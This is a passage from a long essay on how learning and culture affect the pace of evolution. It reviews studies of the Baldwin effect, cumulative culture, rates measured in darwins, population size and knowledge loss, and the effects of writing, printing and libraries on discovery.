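Selection depends on relative fitness, so learning slows genetic change when it gives every animal the same number of extra offspring, and speeds it up when it increases the relative advantage of animals with strong genes. Suppose that without learning, an animal with weak genes has two offspring and one with strong genes has four. If learning gives each two more, they have four and six, and the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.5. If learning gives the weaker animal one more and the stronger animal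 four more, they have three and eight, and the ratio rises to about 2.7.

Both effects appear in Hinton and Nowlan's model. An organism with ten switches does much better than one with 15, a difference that wouldn't exist without learning. But an organism with five switches does almost as well as a perfect one, so learning hides most of the difference between them.

*Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* notes that skills are more likely to become innate when learning them is demanding, and that if learning is easy enough, the genes may not change at all. Burtsev and colleagues argue that if learning takes time or energy, animals born with the skill should eventually take over. But in their simulations, the organisms with the most chances to learn ended up with fewer inherited adaptations.

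Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, tested how learning affects evolution in fruit flies over 47 generations. They offered the flies orange and pineapple jelly to lay eggs on. In some populations they bred only from eggs laid on orange, and in others only from eggs laid on pineapple. Half of the populations in each group also had a chance to learn which jelly to avoid, because it contained bitter-tasting quinine for three hours. They bred from eggs laid several hours later, when neither jelly contained quinine.

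Learning had opposite effects on innate preference in the two groups. After 46 generations, untrained flies from pineapple populations that had been able to learn laid 45 to 52 percent of their eggs on pineapple, compared with 41 to 43 percent for flies from pineapple populations that had not. In the orange populations, the chance to learn led to a weaker innate preference for orange.

The pineapple result is hard to interpret. By the end of the experiment, those flies hardly responded to the training their ancestors had received in every generation, so it is unclear how learning strengthened their preference. An insecticide accident had also left only four populations of each pineapple type. Still, the experiment shows that the effect of learning can differ even between populations with the same ancestors.

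Evidence from nature is even weaker. *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (2023) describes the Baldwin effect as largely accepted, but Santos and colleagues found no convincing example. They discuss dark-eyed juncos, songbirds that settled in coastal California, apparently helped by a flexible breeding season. Nobody had shown that the new timing later came under genetic control, as the Baldwin effect requires.

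Burtsev and colleagues cite a 1983 study suggesting that the animal groups that evolved fastest had the largest brains for their body size. One would expect this if learning speeds up evolution. But a group whose anatomy was changing quickly for some other reason might also have evolved a larger brain quickly.

### What an animal learns dies with it

Even a strong Baldwin effect would preserve little of what animals learn. It can make a behaviour innate only if the behaviour stays useful for many generations, so it cannot preserve the location of a water hole or a way of opening a new kind of fruit. Brains can store far more information than genomes, but animals cannot genetically pass on what they learn.

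Individual learning makes each animal more successful, but the knowledge doesn't accumulate over generations. An animal might take a month to work out how to crack nuts and then do it for ten years, but its offspring have to work it out for themselves. A thousand generations later, each animal still spends a month learning the skill, and none is better at it than the first.

The skill can outlive its inventor only if another animal copies it. Some groups of wild chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites, but Dennett notes that others never do, even though termites are available, and he treats such differences as a kind of culture. In 1953 a young macaque on the Japanese island of Koshima began to wash sweet potatoes before eating them, and the habit spread through her troop and continued after her death. But it spread so slowly that some researchers suspect many of the monkeys discovered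 it for themselves.

Animals also have to copy a skill often enough for it to last. If each animal that knows the skill passes it on to R others on average, R must be at least 1. With R = 0.9, the number of animals that know a skill would fall from 100 to about 12 in 20 generations, unless others reinvented it. A group can keep R above 1 for centuries and so preserve a skill without anyone improving it.

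## Does culture accumulate, and does it change faster than genes?

Culture accumulates if learners improve what they copy and the next learners copy the improved version. A group that only preserves a skill has a tradition, but its culture doesn't accumulate. In 1993 the psychologist Michael Tomasello and two colleagues compared accumulation to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that can turn forwards but can't slip back. Suppose one animal learns to crack nuts with a stone. A second copies it and starts resting the nut on a flat rock. A third copies both habits and wedges the rock so that it doesn't wobble. After enough of these improvements, the technique is beyond anything a single animal could work out in a lifetime.

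The accuracy of copying limits how many techniques a group can accumulate. Suppose a group invents two techniques per generation and forgets a tenth of those it has. Its stock stops growing at 20, because it then forgets as many as it invents. If it forgets only a hundredth, the stock can grow to 200 at the same rate of invention. Growth still slows as the stock approaches its limit. For accumulation to speed up, invention has to speed up, for example because people can combine old techniques into new ones.

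Psychologists have reproduced the ratchet in the laboratory with chains of people, each of whom learns from the one before. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews such experiments with paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets. Accumulation was more likely when people could teach or talk to one another, but it did not require them to understand why something worked. In an experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, people moved weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. The wheels got faster along the chain, but later participants understood the physics no better than earlier ones.

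### When did the ratchet start?

Stone tools offer the longest record. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps that ancient toolmakers needed to produce their tools. They examined 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert. To estimate what individuals can achieve without cumulative culture, they counted the steps in tools made by other primates, by people with no training and by striking stones at random. This baseline ranged from one to six steps. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the ranges for the two later periods:

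| Period | Steps per tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

Only the last group clearly exceeds the baseline, so Paige and Perreault conclude that human ancestors relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. Tools with handles and the regular use of fire date from the same broad period.

The longest sequence gained three steps between the first two periods and 11 between the last two. This apparent acceleration may reflect sample size, because later periods usually leave more sites and the longest item in a sample tends to get longer as the sample grows. Counting steps may also miss some of the earlier progress. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* (2026) found that the actions used to make Acheulean tools, such as handaxes, had more layers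 of organisation than those used to make the older Oldowan tools. Wooden tools rarely survive, so the ratchet could have started earlier in materials that left no trace.

It is hard to tell how much culture the older tools required. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) looked for gaps between dated Oldowan sites and found none long enough to suggest that people had lost the knowledge of toolmaking. We would expect this if each generation had learned from the last, but also if individuals could easily reinvent the tools, and *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (2022) found that untrained people could work out the early techniques without a demonstration.

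Handaxes are even more puzzling, because people made them for over a million years with little change. *The Acheulean handaxe* compares them to birdsong, which depends partly on genes. It points out that if handaxes were fully cultural, it is hard to explain why stone tools changed much faster after handaxes disappeared 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. If the comparison is right, the speed-up partly reflects a change from genetic to cultural inheritance, as the theory of information carriers would predict. The evidence for a genetic contribution is indirect, though, since nobody has identified the genes.

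### Other animals accumulate culture too

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that animal culture can also accumulate, although researchers long thought that only human culture did. Humpback whale songs, for example, spread between groups and become more complex over time (Arizona State University, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024). Morgan and Feldman also considered what animals pass on besides genes and culture, such as chemical marks on DNA and the effects of a mother's condition on her young. These changes can also build up over generations, but the buildup eventually stops.

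They think human culture is different because it is open-ended. Thomas Morgan told SciTechDaily that it can accumulate "but then it never has to stop". The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* adds that animal cultures affect only a few activities, such as courtship and feeding, while humans keep extending theirs to new activities. Whales can no longer learn a song or gain anything from it once it gets too complicated, but people who reach the limit of one technique can take up another.

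Open-endedness matters more than accumulation alone for the theory of accelerating change, because a process with a low ceiling cannot keep speeding up. The historical record can show that human culture has not stopped accumulating so far, but not that it has no ceiling.

### How to measure the speed of evolution

Biologists measure how fast a trait changes in units called darwins. If its average size goes from x₁ to x₂ over an interval Δt, measured in millions of years, then

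rate in darwins = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt.

Because the unit uses logarithms, it measures proportional change, so a 10% increase in length over the same period gives the same rate for a mouse as for an elephant. One darwin is a change by a factor of about 2.7 in a million years. If the average arrowhead grows from 50 to 55 millimetres in 200 years, the difference in logarithms is 0.095 and the interval is 0.0002 million years, so the rate is about 480 darwins.

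The other common unit, the haldane, counts standard deviations per generation:

rate in haldanes = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / (s × g).

Here s is the standard deviation of the logarithms, pooled over both samples, and g is the number of generations between them. If s is 0.2 for the arrowheads and a generation is 20 years, their rate is about 0.05 haldanes. Haldanes measure change relative to the variation on which selection can act. They are easy to miscalculate. In *Correction*, Geiger, Sanchez-Villagra and Lindholm (2023) redid an analysis of house mice because they had used each sample's own standard deviation instead of the pooled one.

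Measured rates in either unit depend strongly on the length of the interval, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Suppose the wall thickness of a village's pots follows a random walk, rising or falling by 0.1 percent each year with equal probability. After n years, the average squared change is n times the squared yearly change, so the typical net change is √n times the yearly one. Dividing by n years gives a rate that falls as 1/√n.

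| Interval | Typical net change | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1% | 1,000 darwins |
| 100 years | 1% | 100 darwins |
| 10,000 years | 10% | 10 darwins |

An interval 100 times longer gives a rate 10 times lower, even though the potters behave in the same way throughout. If the thickness fluctuates around a fixed value, the rate falls faster, in inverse proportion to the interval, because the net change stops growing. Only a trait that changes steadily in one direction has the same rate at every interval.

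Archaeologists can often date recent objects to within a few years, but ancient ones only to within centuries or millennia. They therefore measure recent change over shorter intervals, which can make it look faster even if the rate of change hasn't increased.

### Does culture change faster than biology?

*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault 2012) was the first systematic comparison of cultural and biological rates of change. Perreault collected 573 rates from archaeological studies, most of them North American, that measured traits such as the length of stone points, the thickness of pots and the depth of pit houses. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of wild and fossil animals. He used darwins because archaeologists seldom report standard deviations and the length of a cultural generation is unclear.

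Rates of cultural change also fell as the interval grew. They were lower for older objects too, and objects ten times as old had rates a little over half as high. Perreault concludes that the interval effect explains at least part of the apparent speed-up in the archaeological record.

He then fitted a line to each group of rates and compared them at equal intervals:

| Interval | Artefacts | Animals | Ratio of rates |
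|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21,989 darwins (2.2% change) | 14,707 darwins (1.5% change) | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 349 darwins (42% change) | 61 darwins (6% change) | 5.7 |

Culture changes only slightly faster than animals do when measured over a year, but its lead grows over longer intervals because cultural rates fall more slowly. Cultural rates are proportional to the interval to the power −0.60, and animal rates to the interval to the power −0.79. The exponent would be −0.5 for a random walk and −1 for a trait fluctuating around a fixed size. The artefacts therefore changed much like a random walk, while the animals stayed closer to their original size.

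Perreault writes that cultural change accumulates "at an increasingly faster pace", but his numbers don't show acceleration. Over an interval a thousand times longer, the artefacts changed only about 16 times as much on the logarithmic scale. Culture's lead over animals grows with the interval even though the rate of cultural change does not increase.

The study also measures only changes in size, such as arrowheads getting longer, so it leaves out changes such as people replacing bows with guns. Perreault used only series from places where the same population seemed to have stayed. Archaeologists can mistake rapid change for the arrival of new people, so this choice may have excluded some of the fastest changes. His figures may therefore understate how fast culture can change over short periods.

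A study of modern culture reached a seemingly opposite result. In 2020 Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues compared four kinds of cultural product with animals in the wild. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* lists the data:

- 17,094 songs from the US charts, 1960–2010
- 2,210 car models sold in the United States, 1950–2010
- 2,203 American, Irish and English novels, 1840–1890
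- 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal*, 1960–2008

The researchers tracked traits such as loud guitars in songs, engine power in cars and the topics of novels and articles. These changed about as fast as the traits of the animals, which included Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth. About a quarter of the cultural traits tended to return to an average level, according to ZME Science. Leroi suggests that audiences like only moderate novelty, so guitar rock, for example, goes out of fashion and comes back.

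Biologists had studied these animals because they hoped to see them evolve within decades, and Lambert and colleagues regard their rates of evolution as close to the upper limit for animals. Perreault's lines imply that artefacts change about three times as fast as the average animal over 50 years. Choosing unusually fast-evolving animals could easily close a gap of that size, so the two studies may not conflict.

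Perreault objected that the animals also reproduce about once a year. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), he said the relevant comparison is with a species whose generations are as long as ours. In his own study, which assumed human generations of 20 years, culture changed faster than biology per generation at every interval. Leroi answered that a song's "offspring" are the songs it inspires, which take about a year to appear, so a comparison with short-lived animals is fair. But he agreed that even the slowest of his cultural products changed faster than human biology.

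Leroi's comparison suggests that culture does not always evolve faster than DNA, since moths can evolve genetically as fast as popular music changes. Perreault's shows that culture lets a long-lived animal like us change in months or years, without waiting for children to grow up. The theory of accelerating change depends only on Perreault's result, because humans could not have adapted at the speed of moths by genetic evolution. Lambert and colleagues also had no data on computers or phones, which Leroi expects would "almost certainly" turn out to evolve very fast compared with living things.

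More recently, Perreault estimated how much culture sped up the spread of humans across the Earth (Cottier 2026, *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*). Using range maps for nearly 6,000 mammal species, Perreault worked out how the area that related species occupy depends on the age of their lineage, the number of species and the variety of body sizes. Based on these relationships, a typical group of mammals would need 88 million years and some 2,200 species to cover as much land as humans, a single species, did in under 300,000 years.

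The factor of about 300 is uncertain, partly because humans occupy as much land as all other mammals combined, so the calculation extends a trend far beyond the species it was based on. The cultural evolution researcher Alex Mesoudi, who was not involved, points out that cooperation, language or individual intelligence could also have contributed. The estimate is also an average over the whole period, so it doesn't show whether cultural change was speeding up.

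### Is culture taking over from genes?

Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argue that culture is becoming the main system of human inheritance. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* quotes Waring as saying that human evolution "seems to be changing gears". An earlier version of their paper, Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, explains culture's speed with an equation that breeders use to predict how much a trait will change:

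ΔZ = h²S / G.

ΔZ is the change per unit of time. Heritability, h², is the share of the differences between individuals that is inherited. The selection differential, S, is how far the chosen parents differ from the average, and G is the generation time. Suppose only the taller plants in a field reproduce, and they are on average 10 centimetres taller than the field as a whole. If h² is 0.3 and a generation takes a year, next year's plants will be on average 3 centimetres taller than this year's.

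Culture can have an advantage over genes in all three terms. A cultural generation is the time between learning something and passing it on, which can be a few seconds, whereas a human generation takes decades. Learners can choose an expert to imitate, which raises S, and teachers correct mistakes, which can raise h². The shorter generation is the most certain of these advantages. Waring and Wood acknowledge that cultural heritability varies widely and that learning from many people at once can reduce S.

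Waring and Wood also propose that selection increasingly acts on groups. In one of their examples, early farmers were less healthy than their predecessors, but organised agricultural states spread over most of the world. They expect people to depend more on their groups as culture becomes more important, the way cells came to depend on the body.

To track the shift, they define an index for any human trait. If culture explains a share C of the differences between people and genes explain a share G, the index is C / (C + G). For a trait with C = 30 percent and G = 20 percent, it is 0.6. A second index measures how much of the variation in people's reproductive success lies between groups. A rise in both over time would support the theory, but separating genetic from cultural causes is difficult, and the proposal alone does not show that either index is rising.

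Human genes are still evolving. Bassi (2026), in *Humans Are Still Evolving*, reports on a study of ancient and modern DNA from thousands of people in western Eurasia, which found nearly 500 genetic variants that natural selection had favoured or opposed in recent history. This doesn't refute Waring and Wood, because genes and culture can change at the same time, and culture can even cause genetic change. For example, the ability to digest milk in adulthood spread after people began to keep dairy animals.

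In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, Waring and Wood make the stronger claim that culture increasingly bypasses genetic evolution and weakens it. This resembles the hiding effect of learning. If glasses correct poor eyesight, selection does little to remove the genes that cause it. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* notes that not all researchers accept this claim. The claim is plausible for problems that medicine or technology can solve, but the ancient DNA suggests that it has been far from true of human biology as a whole.

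Waring and Wood compare the shift to DNA's replacement of RNA, which would make it another case of one information carrier replacing another. The comparison only partly fits, because culture cannot take over building the bodies and brains it needs to exist.

### How groups lose knowledge

Accumulated culture can also be lost. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes an archaeological record with long quiet periods, sudden bursts of new tools and dramatic losses. The most debated loss happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's roughly 4,000 people used a much simpler set of tools than Aboriginal people on the mainland. According to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, the Tasmanians had lost skills their ancestors had, such as making bone tools.

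In 2004 Henrich proposed that their population had been too small to maintain these skills. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse, but a few do better, through luck or a useful mistake. Let α be how far a typical copy falls short, β how much the copies vary, and N the number of learners. The average skill then changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

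The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having many learners, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who surpasses the person they copy. The two balance when N = e^(α/β − 0.577), which is about 600 people if α is seven times β and about 12,000 if α is ten times β, as it might be for a harder skill. A population of 4,000 would then keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

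Because of the logarithm, each additional person helps less than the last. Growth from a thousand people to a million adds as much to the rate of improvement as growth from a million to a billion. Other models give population a larger role. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models groups that combine their inventions into new ones, and small differences in population have disproportionate effects on the number of techniques. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (2026) describes a feedback in which better technology supports more people, who sustain more technology. A population can then settle either at a small size with simple technology or at a large size with advanced technology.

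In 2013, Derex and colleagues used a computer game to test the effect of group size. Players in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and could then learn from one another over several rounds. Larger groups were better at preserving both skills and improved on them more often. The experiment shows that having more people to learn from can protect knowledge, but it doesn't show that a population of 40,000 has the same advantage over one of 4,000, since nobody learns directly from thousands of people.

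*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that partly connected groups can also accumulate more than fully connected ones. One likely reason is that separate groups try different approaches and have more to combine when they meet, whereas a fully connected group may settle on one approach too early.

Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected the population explanation in 2016. They argued that Henrich's result depends on learners finding and copying the most skilled person in the whole population, although people in small societies often learn from their parents. They also pointed out that studies of recent hunter-gatherers had mostly found no link between population and the number or complexity of tools. The risks of the local environment predicted both better than population did. They also disputed the Tasmanian case, arguing that people may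 give up a tool because they no longer need it.

Henrich and others replied that the relevant number is how many people share ideas, which a census of one group does not measure. A small band that trades with its neighbours can draw on inventions from a much larger population. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because archaeologists can rarely tell how many people were in contact.

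Pacific islands provide a cleaner comparison because the sea limits contact. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of fishing and shore-gathering tools in ten island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had about 250 times as many people but only about five times as many kinds of tools. Larger populations generally had more kinds, but the relationship was loose. Yap had 43 with about 4,800 people, while the Trobriand Islands had only 19 with 8,000. This evidence supports an effect of population size, but ten societies are too few to rule out other causes.

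### The cost of learning

Accumulation creates another limit, because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Mesoudi (2011) models this growing burden in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*. Suppose, for illustration, that a person has 40 years to learn and invent, and that each technique takes six months to learn. Learning 60 techniques leaves ten years for invention. Once there are 80 to learn, no time is left, and accumulation stops even if nobody forgets anything.

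Better teaching raises the limit. If each technique takes three months to learn, a person can master 160. Specialisation also raises it, since two people who learn different techniques can know twice as many between them. But if only three people can build a boat, they may all die in one bad winter, and the skill would be lost. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a model in which specialisation increases what a population knows but can make it less able to withstand a sharp fall in numbers.

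## Did writing, printing and computer networks speed up discovery?

A written record can preserve a skill even if everyone who has it dies, and it lets people learn from strangers. Writing, printing and computer networks should therefore ease the limits that memory and group size place on culture. Economists test whether they also sped up discovery by looking for natural experiments, in which some places or people gained or lost access to a medium while similar ones did not.

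The theory of accelerating change depends on new media having a growth-rate effect, not just a level effect. Suppose a region produces 100 inventions a year and the number grows by 1 percent a year. A new medium has a level effect if it raises output by 20 percent once and leaves the growth rate unchanged. It has a growth-rate effect if it raises the growth rate from 1 to 2 percent a year.

| Inventions per year | At the start | After 20 years | After 100 years |
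|---|---|---|---|
| No new medium | 100 | 122 | 270 |
| Level effect | 120 | 146 | 325 |
| Growth-rate effect | 100 | 149 | 724 |

The two effects look almost the same after 20 years, but only the second keeps widening the gap.

### Writing

Writing offers no good natural experiment, because too few societies invented it and all other literate societies borrowed the idea. Cheng, Stasavage and Wang (2023), in *The Written Word and the Development of the State*, count three independent inventions, in Sumer, China and Mesoamerica. Many scholars add Egypt.

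In Sumer, now southern Iraq, writing began as bookkeeping. Most of the earliest tablets, from a little before 3000 BCE, record goods, land and labour, and most of the others are word lists for training scribes. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat argued that the signs developed from clay tokens that people had used for counting since about 8000 BCE.

In Mesopotamia, science developed long after writing. The oldest known literary texts from the region date from about 2600 BCE, and most of the surviving Babylonian mathematics from around 1800 BCE. By about 650 BCE, more than 2,500 years after the first tablets, astronomers in Babylon were keeping regular diaries of the sky. Their successors used centuries of these records to predict eclipses, which is clearly cumulative science.

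Greece had a similar delay. Palace clerks used a script called Linear B from about 1400 to 1200 BCE, almost entirely for accounts. The palaces then fell, and Greeks seem to have stopped writing for about four centuries. They adopted an alphabet around 800 BCE and were writing natural philosophy within about 250 years. Clay tablets survive better than papyrus, so earlier scholarly writing may have been lost. Still, both cases suggest people can use writing for a very long time without using it for science.

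### Printing and the growth of cities

Johannes Gutenberg set up his printing press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Dittmar (2011) examined what happened to the cities that soon acquired their own presses. Income figures don't exist for most of them, so he used population growth as a sign of prosperity. More people died in these cities than were born there, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants.

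His main comparison covers 495 cities, 135 of which had a press by 1500. He allowed for differences in size, country, location, universities and political institutions. The cities with early presses had not grown measurably faster than the others in the century before 1500. In the century after, they grew to be about 21 percent larger than comparable cities.

Printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow. To rule this out, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz. Most early printers had trained there or learned from someone who had, and the metal alloy for casting type was a trade secret until a manual described it in 1540. So cities near Mainz were more likely to get an early press for a reason that had little to do with their prospects for growth.

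Doubling the distance from Mainz lowered a city's chance of having an early press by about 4 percentage points and its growth in the following century by about 2 percent. If distance mattered only because of the press, then a 4-point higher chance of having a press added 2 percent to growth, and a press itself added 25 times as much, or roughly 50 percent. Dittmar's exact calculation gives 78 percent, but the margin of error runs from about 1 percent to more than 200 percent.

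The method fails if cities near Mainz had some other advantage. Dittmar found no statistically significant link between distance from Mainz and growth in the century before 1500. However, his estimate for that century is larger than the one for the century after, and it misses significance only because it is less precise. An earlier version of the calculation gave an estimate in the opposite direction, which was also not significant. The data therefore can't rule out an older advantage. A better argument for the method is that Dittmar found no significant result when he instead used distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg.

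Other research confirms that presses did not spread at random. In the Holy Roman Empire, cities with many monasteries adopted printing at more than twice the rate of cities with few, according to Wegmueller and Sussman (2025), in *Tradition Meets Innovation*. Growth may also have had other causes. *The Fall of Constantinople and the Rise of the West* (2023) reports that cities that received Greek migrants in the late fifteenth century also grew considerably faster in the sixteenth. Some of these migrants brought ancient learning.

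Dittmar's results on city growth are good evidence that printing helped trade, but they provide little evidence about its effect on science. Most of the growth advantage of cities with early presses came from seaports. Ports with early presses became about four times as large as comparable ports without them, though this figure rests on only 16 printing ports. Away from the coast, the advantage was about 10 percent and not statistically significant. Dittmar attributes this pattern to the hundreds of printed manuals that taught merchants to convert currencies, calculate interest and keep accounts. Industrial techniques still spread mainly when skilled workers moved.

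### Printing and science

*The Economic Origins of Modern Science* (Dittmar 2019, preliminary draft) examines how university science changed after printing. Two hundred pages of a book cost close to 100 days of an unskilled worker's wages in the 1460s and less than one day's by 1600. The median professor at an Italian university earned about as much as a skilled craftsman before printing and about twice as much afterwards. Professors of scientific subjects gained roughly another 25 percent relative to their colleagues. The share of courses on scientific subjects, which had been falling slightly, began to rise.

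To measure discoveries, Dittmar used a 1908 German handbook that lists 1,323 major innovations made between 1200 and 1650. Their number did not grow before 1450 but grew steadily afterwards. He also counted the scientists active in each of 2,202 European cities. After 1450, the chance that a university city had at least one scientist in a given half-century rose by 18 percentage points more than in other cities. Cities with royal courts gained almost as much. Universities and courts had existed for centuries, but neither had made scientific activity more likely before printing.

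This evidence has no proper comparison group, because nearly every university city soon had a press. Printing also preserves records, so historians may know of more scientists after 1450 partly because more of their work survived. Dittmar acknowledges both problems. The salary data are less affected by the second problem because they come from university payrolls.

In *How the medium shapes the message*, Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo (2019) studied nearly 40,000 people with biographies in at least 15 language editions of Wikipedia. Relative to world population, the number of these people born each year stayed roughly constant for 1,500 years, then rose by more than 50 percent around the time Gutenberg began printing. There was no similar rise for political and religious leaders. Using distance from Mainz as Dittmar had, they estimated that early presses increased the number of famous scientists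 and artists born in a city but had no significant effect on the number of political leaders.

But fame on Wikipedia is an odd measure of discovery, and Jara-Figueroa and colleagues interpret their result partly as a change in whom people remember. The distance method also measures printing's effect only in cities whose distance determined whether they got an early press. Dittmar thinks printing affected science mostly in cities that would have had an early press regardless of distance.

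The effect of printing also depended on what people printed and whether they dared to print it. After the Reformation began in 1517, printers turned from Latin to the languages people spoke, whose share of titles rose from about 30 percent in 1500 to almost 60 percent in 1600. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, in *Language, Knowledge and Growth*, found that this gave cities access to more ideas, from a wider range of authors. After the Roman Inquisition began work in 1542, the Italian states under its authority still had their presses, but notable people born there became less likely to go into science, according to Dewitte, Drago and colleagues in *Science Under Inquisition*.

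### Printing in East Asia

China had printing centuries before Europe. Buddhist monks began printing from carved wooden blocks under the Tang dynasty (618–907), as part of their competition with Taoists and Confucians, and Chinese craftsmen were making movable type by the eleventh century. Yet China did not pull ahead of Europe in discovery, which suggests that a new medium alone is not enough to speed it up.

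Printing did have large effects in China. Cheng and colleagues found that under the next major dynasty, the Song, prefectures that had once had more Buddhist monasteries had more printing centres and government-supported schools. They also had more people who reached the top rank in the imperial examination without a recent relative having done so. The pattern held only where the emperor had not carried out his persecution of Buddhists in the 840s. The researchers call their results suggestive because they can't date the first presses precisely. In their account, cheap books let more people study for the examination, which supplied officials for a large bureaucracy.

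China's economy was not stagnant in this period either. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) estimates how efficiently China turned labour, land and capital into output. Efficiency rose under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), when China was the richest country in the world, and mostly fell under the Ming and Qing dynasties (1368–1912). China's richest region remained about as prosperous as Britain and the Netherlands until around 1700. These figures measure the economy, not science, but they show no lasting acceleration after printing.

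One explanation is the writing system. Chinese has thousands of characters, which makes a full set of movable type expensive. Angeles (2016), in *The great divergence and the economics of printing*, argues that this gave Chinese printers good reason to prefer carved blocks, while Europe's movable type allowed a far higher output of books.

Hippe (2015) cites Korea as a problem for this view, because it had metal movable type centuries before Gutenberg and had an alphabet, yet saw no economic breakthrough. But Korea is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because its alphabet dates only from the 1440s and educated Koreans went on writing mainly in Chinese characters for centuries.

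Another explanation is that printing needs the right institutions to speed up discovery. In *On the Birth of Science as We Know It*, the economic historian Brad DeLong (2026) lists printing as one of several causes that reinforced one another in Europe, along with competition among divided elites, a craft tradition of making instruments, and religious support for studying nature. He argues that unified empires were good at absorbing improvements into "more of the same". This explanation fits the evidence from Europe, which had universities and rival courts for centuries but little growth in science until it had printing, and from China, which had printing for centuries without the same result. It is hard to test because there are only a few civilisations to compare, and almost any difference between them could be the missing cause.

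### Libraries and cheap books

Modern cases allow better comparisons. Between 1883 and 1919 the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie paid for more than 1,500 public libraries in the United States. *Knowledge Access* (Berkes and Nencka, 2020) compares towns that built these libraries with towns that qualified for a grant and applied, but turned Carnegie down. Patenting rose by 7 to 11 percent more in the library towns over the next 20 years. An earlier version, *‘Novel’ Ideas* (Berkes and Nencka, 2019), explains that the comparison towns had received preliminary approval before refusing, which makes them similar to the library towns in many ways. But Carnegie required towns to pay for their library's upkeep, so the ones that refused may have been poorer or less interested in learning.

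The US patent office created another test when it expanded its network of patent libraries from 1975 to 1997. Before the internet, these were the only places outside the office's headquarters where the public could read and search the full collection of patents. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared areas around new patent libraries with areas around government document libraries in the same state. Patenting within 15 miles rose by 8 to 20 percent, with a preferred estimate of 18 percent. The effect was much weaker beyond 50 miles, about as far as someone might commute.

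Libraries had to apply to join, so some librarians may have applied because they expected local inventors to need access to patents. Furman and colleagues reply that this would explain the result only if librarians had predicted the exact year and place of each increase in patenting. Two other findings suggest that reading patents caused the increase. The effect was largest in chemistry, where patents tend to contain specific, usable information, and the additional patents mostly used technical words that were new to the region but already in use elsewhere in the country.

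A new institution can also raise patenting just by attracting people. Michael Andrews, cited by Furman and colleagues, compared places that won a new American university with the runners-up. Patenting rose by 45 percent more in the winning places, mainly because their population grew.

The Second World War made some scientific books much cheaper. In 1942 the US government began letting American publishers reprint German science books whose copyrights it had seized. The price of one multi-volume chemistry handbook fell from $2,000 to $400. Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser compared the reprinted books with Swiss books in the same fields, whose copyrights remained in force because Switzerland was neutral. Citations to the German books rose more than citations to the Swiss ones. Furman and colleagues note that scientific output increased most in regions whose libraries bought the reprints. The main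 weakness of this evidence is that publishers reprinted books they expected to be useful, and demand for those might have risen anyway.

### Losing access

If access to knowledge speeds up discovery, losing that access should slow discovery. The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues and journals on the other side, and the victors boycotted German and Austrian scientists into the 1920s. In 2018 Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own side.

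After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in top journals than the second, did less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The loss was about twice as large for scientists who had depended on the most cited 1 percent of research as for those who had depended on the top 3 percent. Access to a small amount of excellent work seems to matter far more than the total amount available. However, the scientists lost conferences, visits and correspondence as well as journals, so the study can't isolate the effect of printed work. The war may also have harmed some fields more than others for unrelated reasons.

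Secrecy orders on American patents during the Second World War had a similar effect. Daniel Gross, whose research Furman and colleagues summarise, found that later inventors were less likely to cite patents that the government had kept secret for longer. The inventions already existed, and the main change was who could read about them. But citations show only whether inventors built on those particular patents, and inventors may have found other ways to solve the same problems.

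### Computer networks

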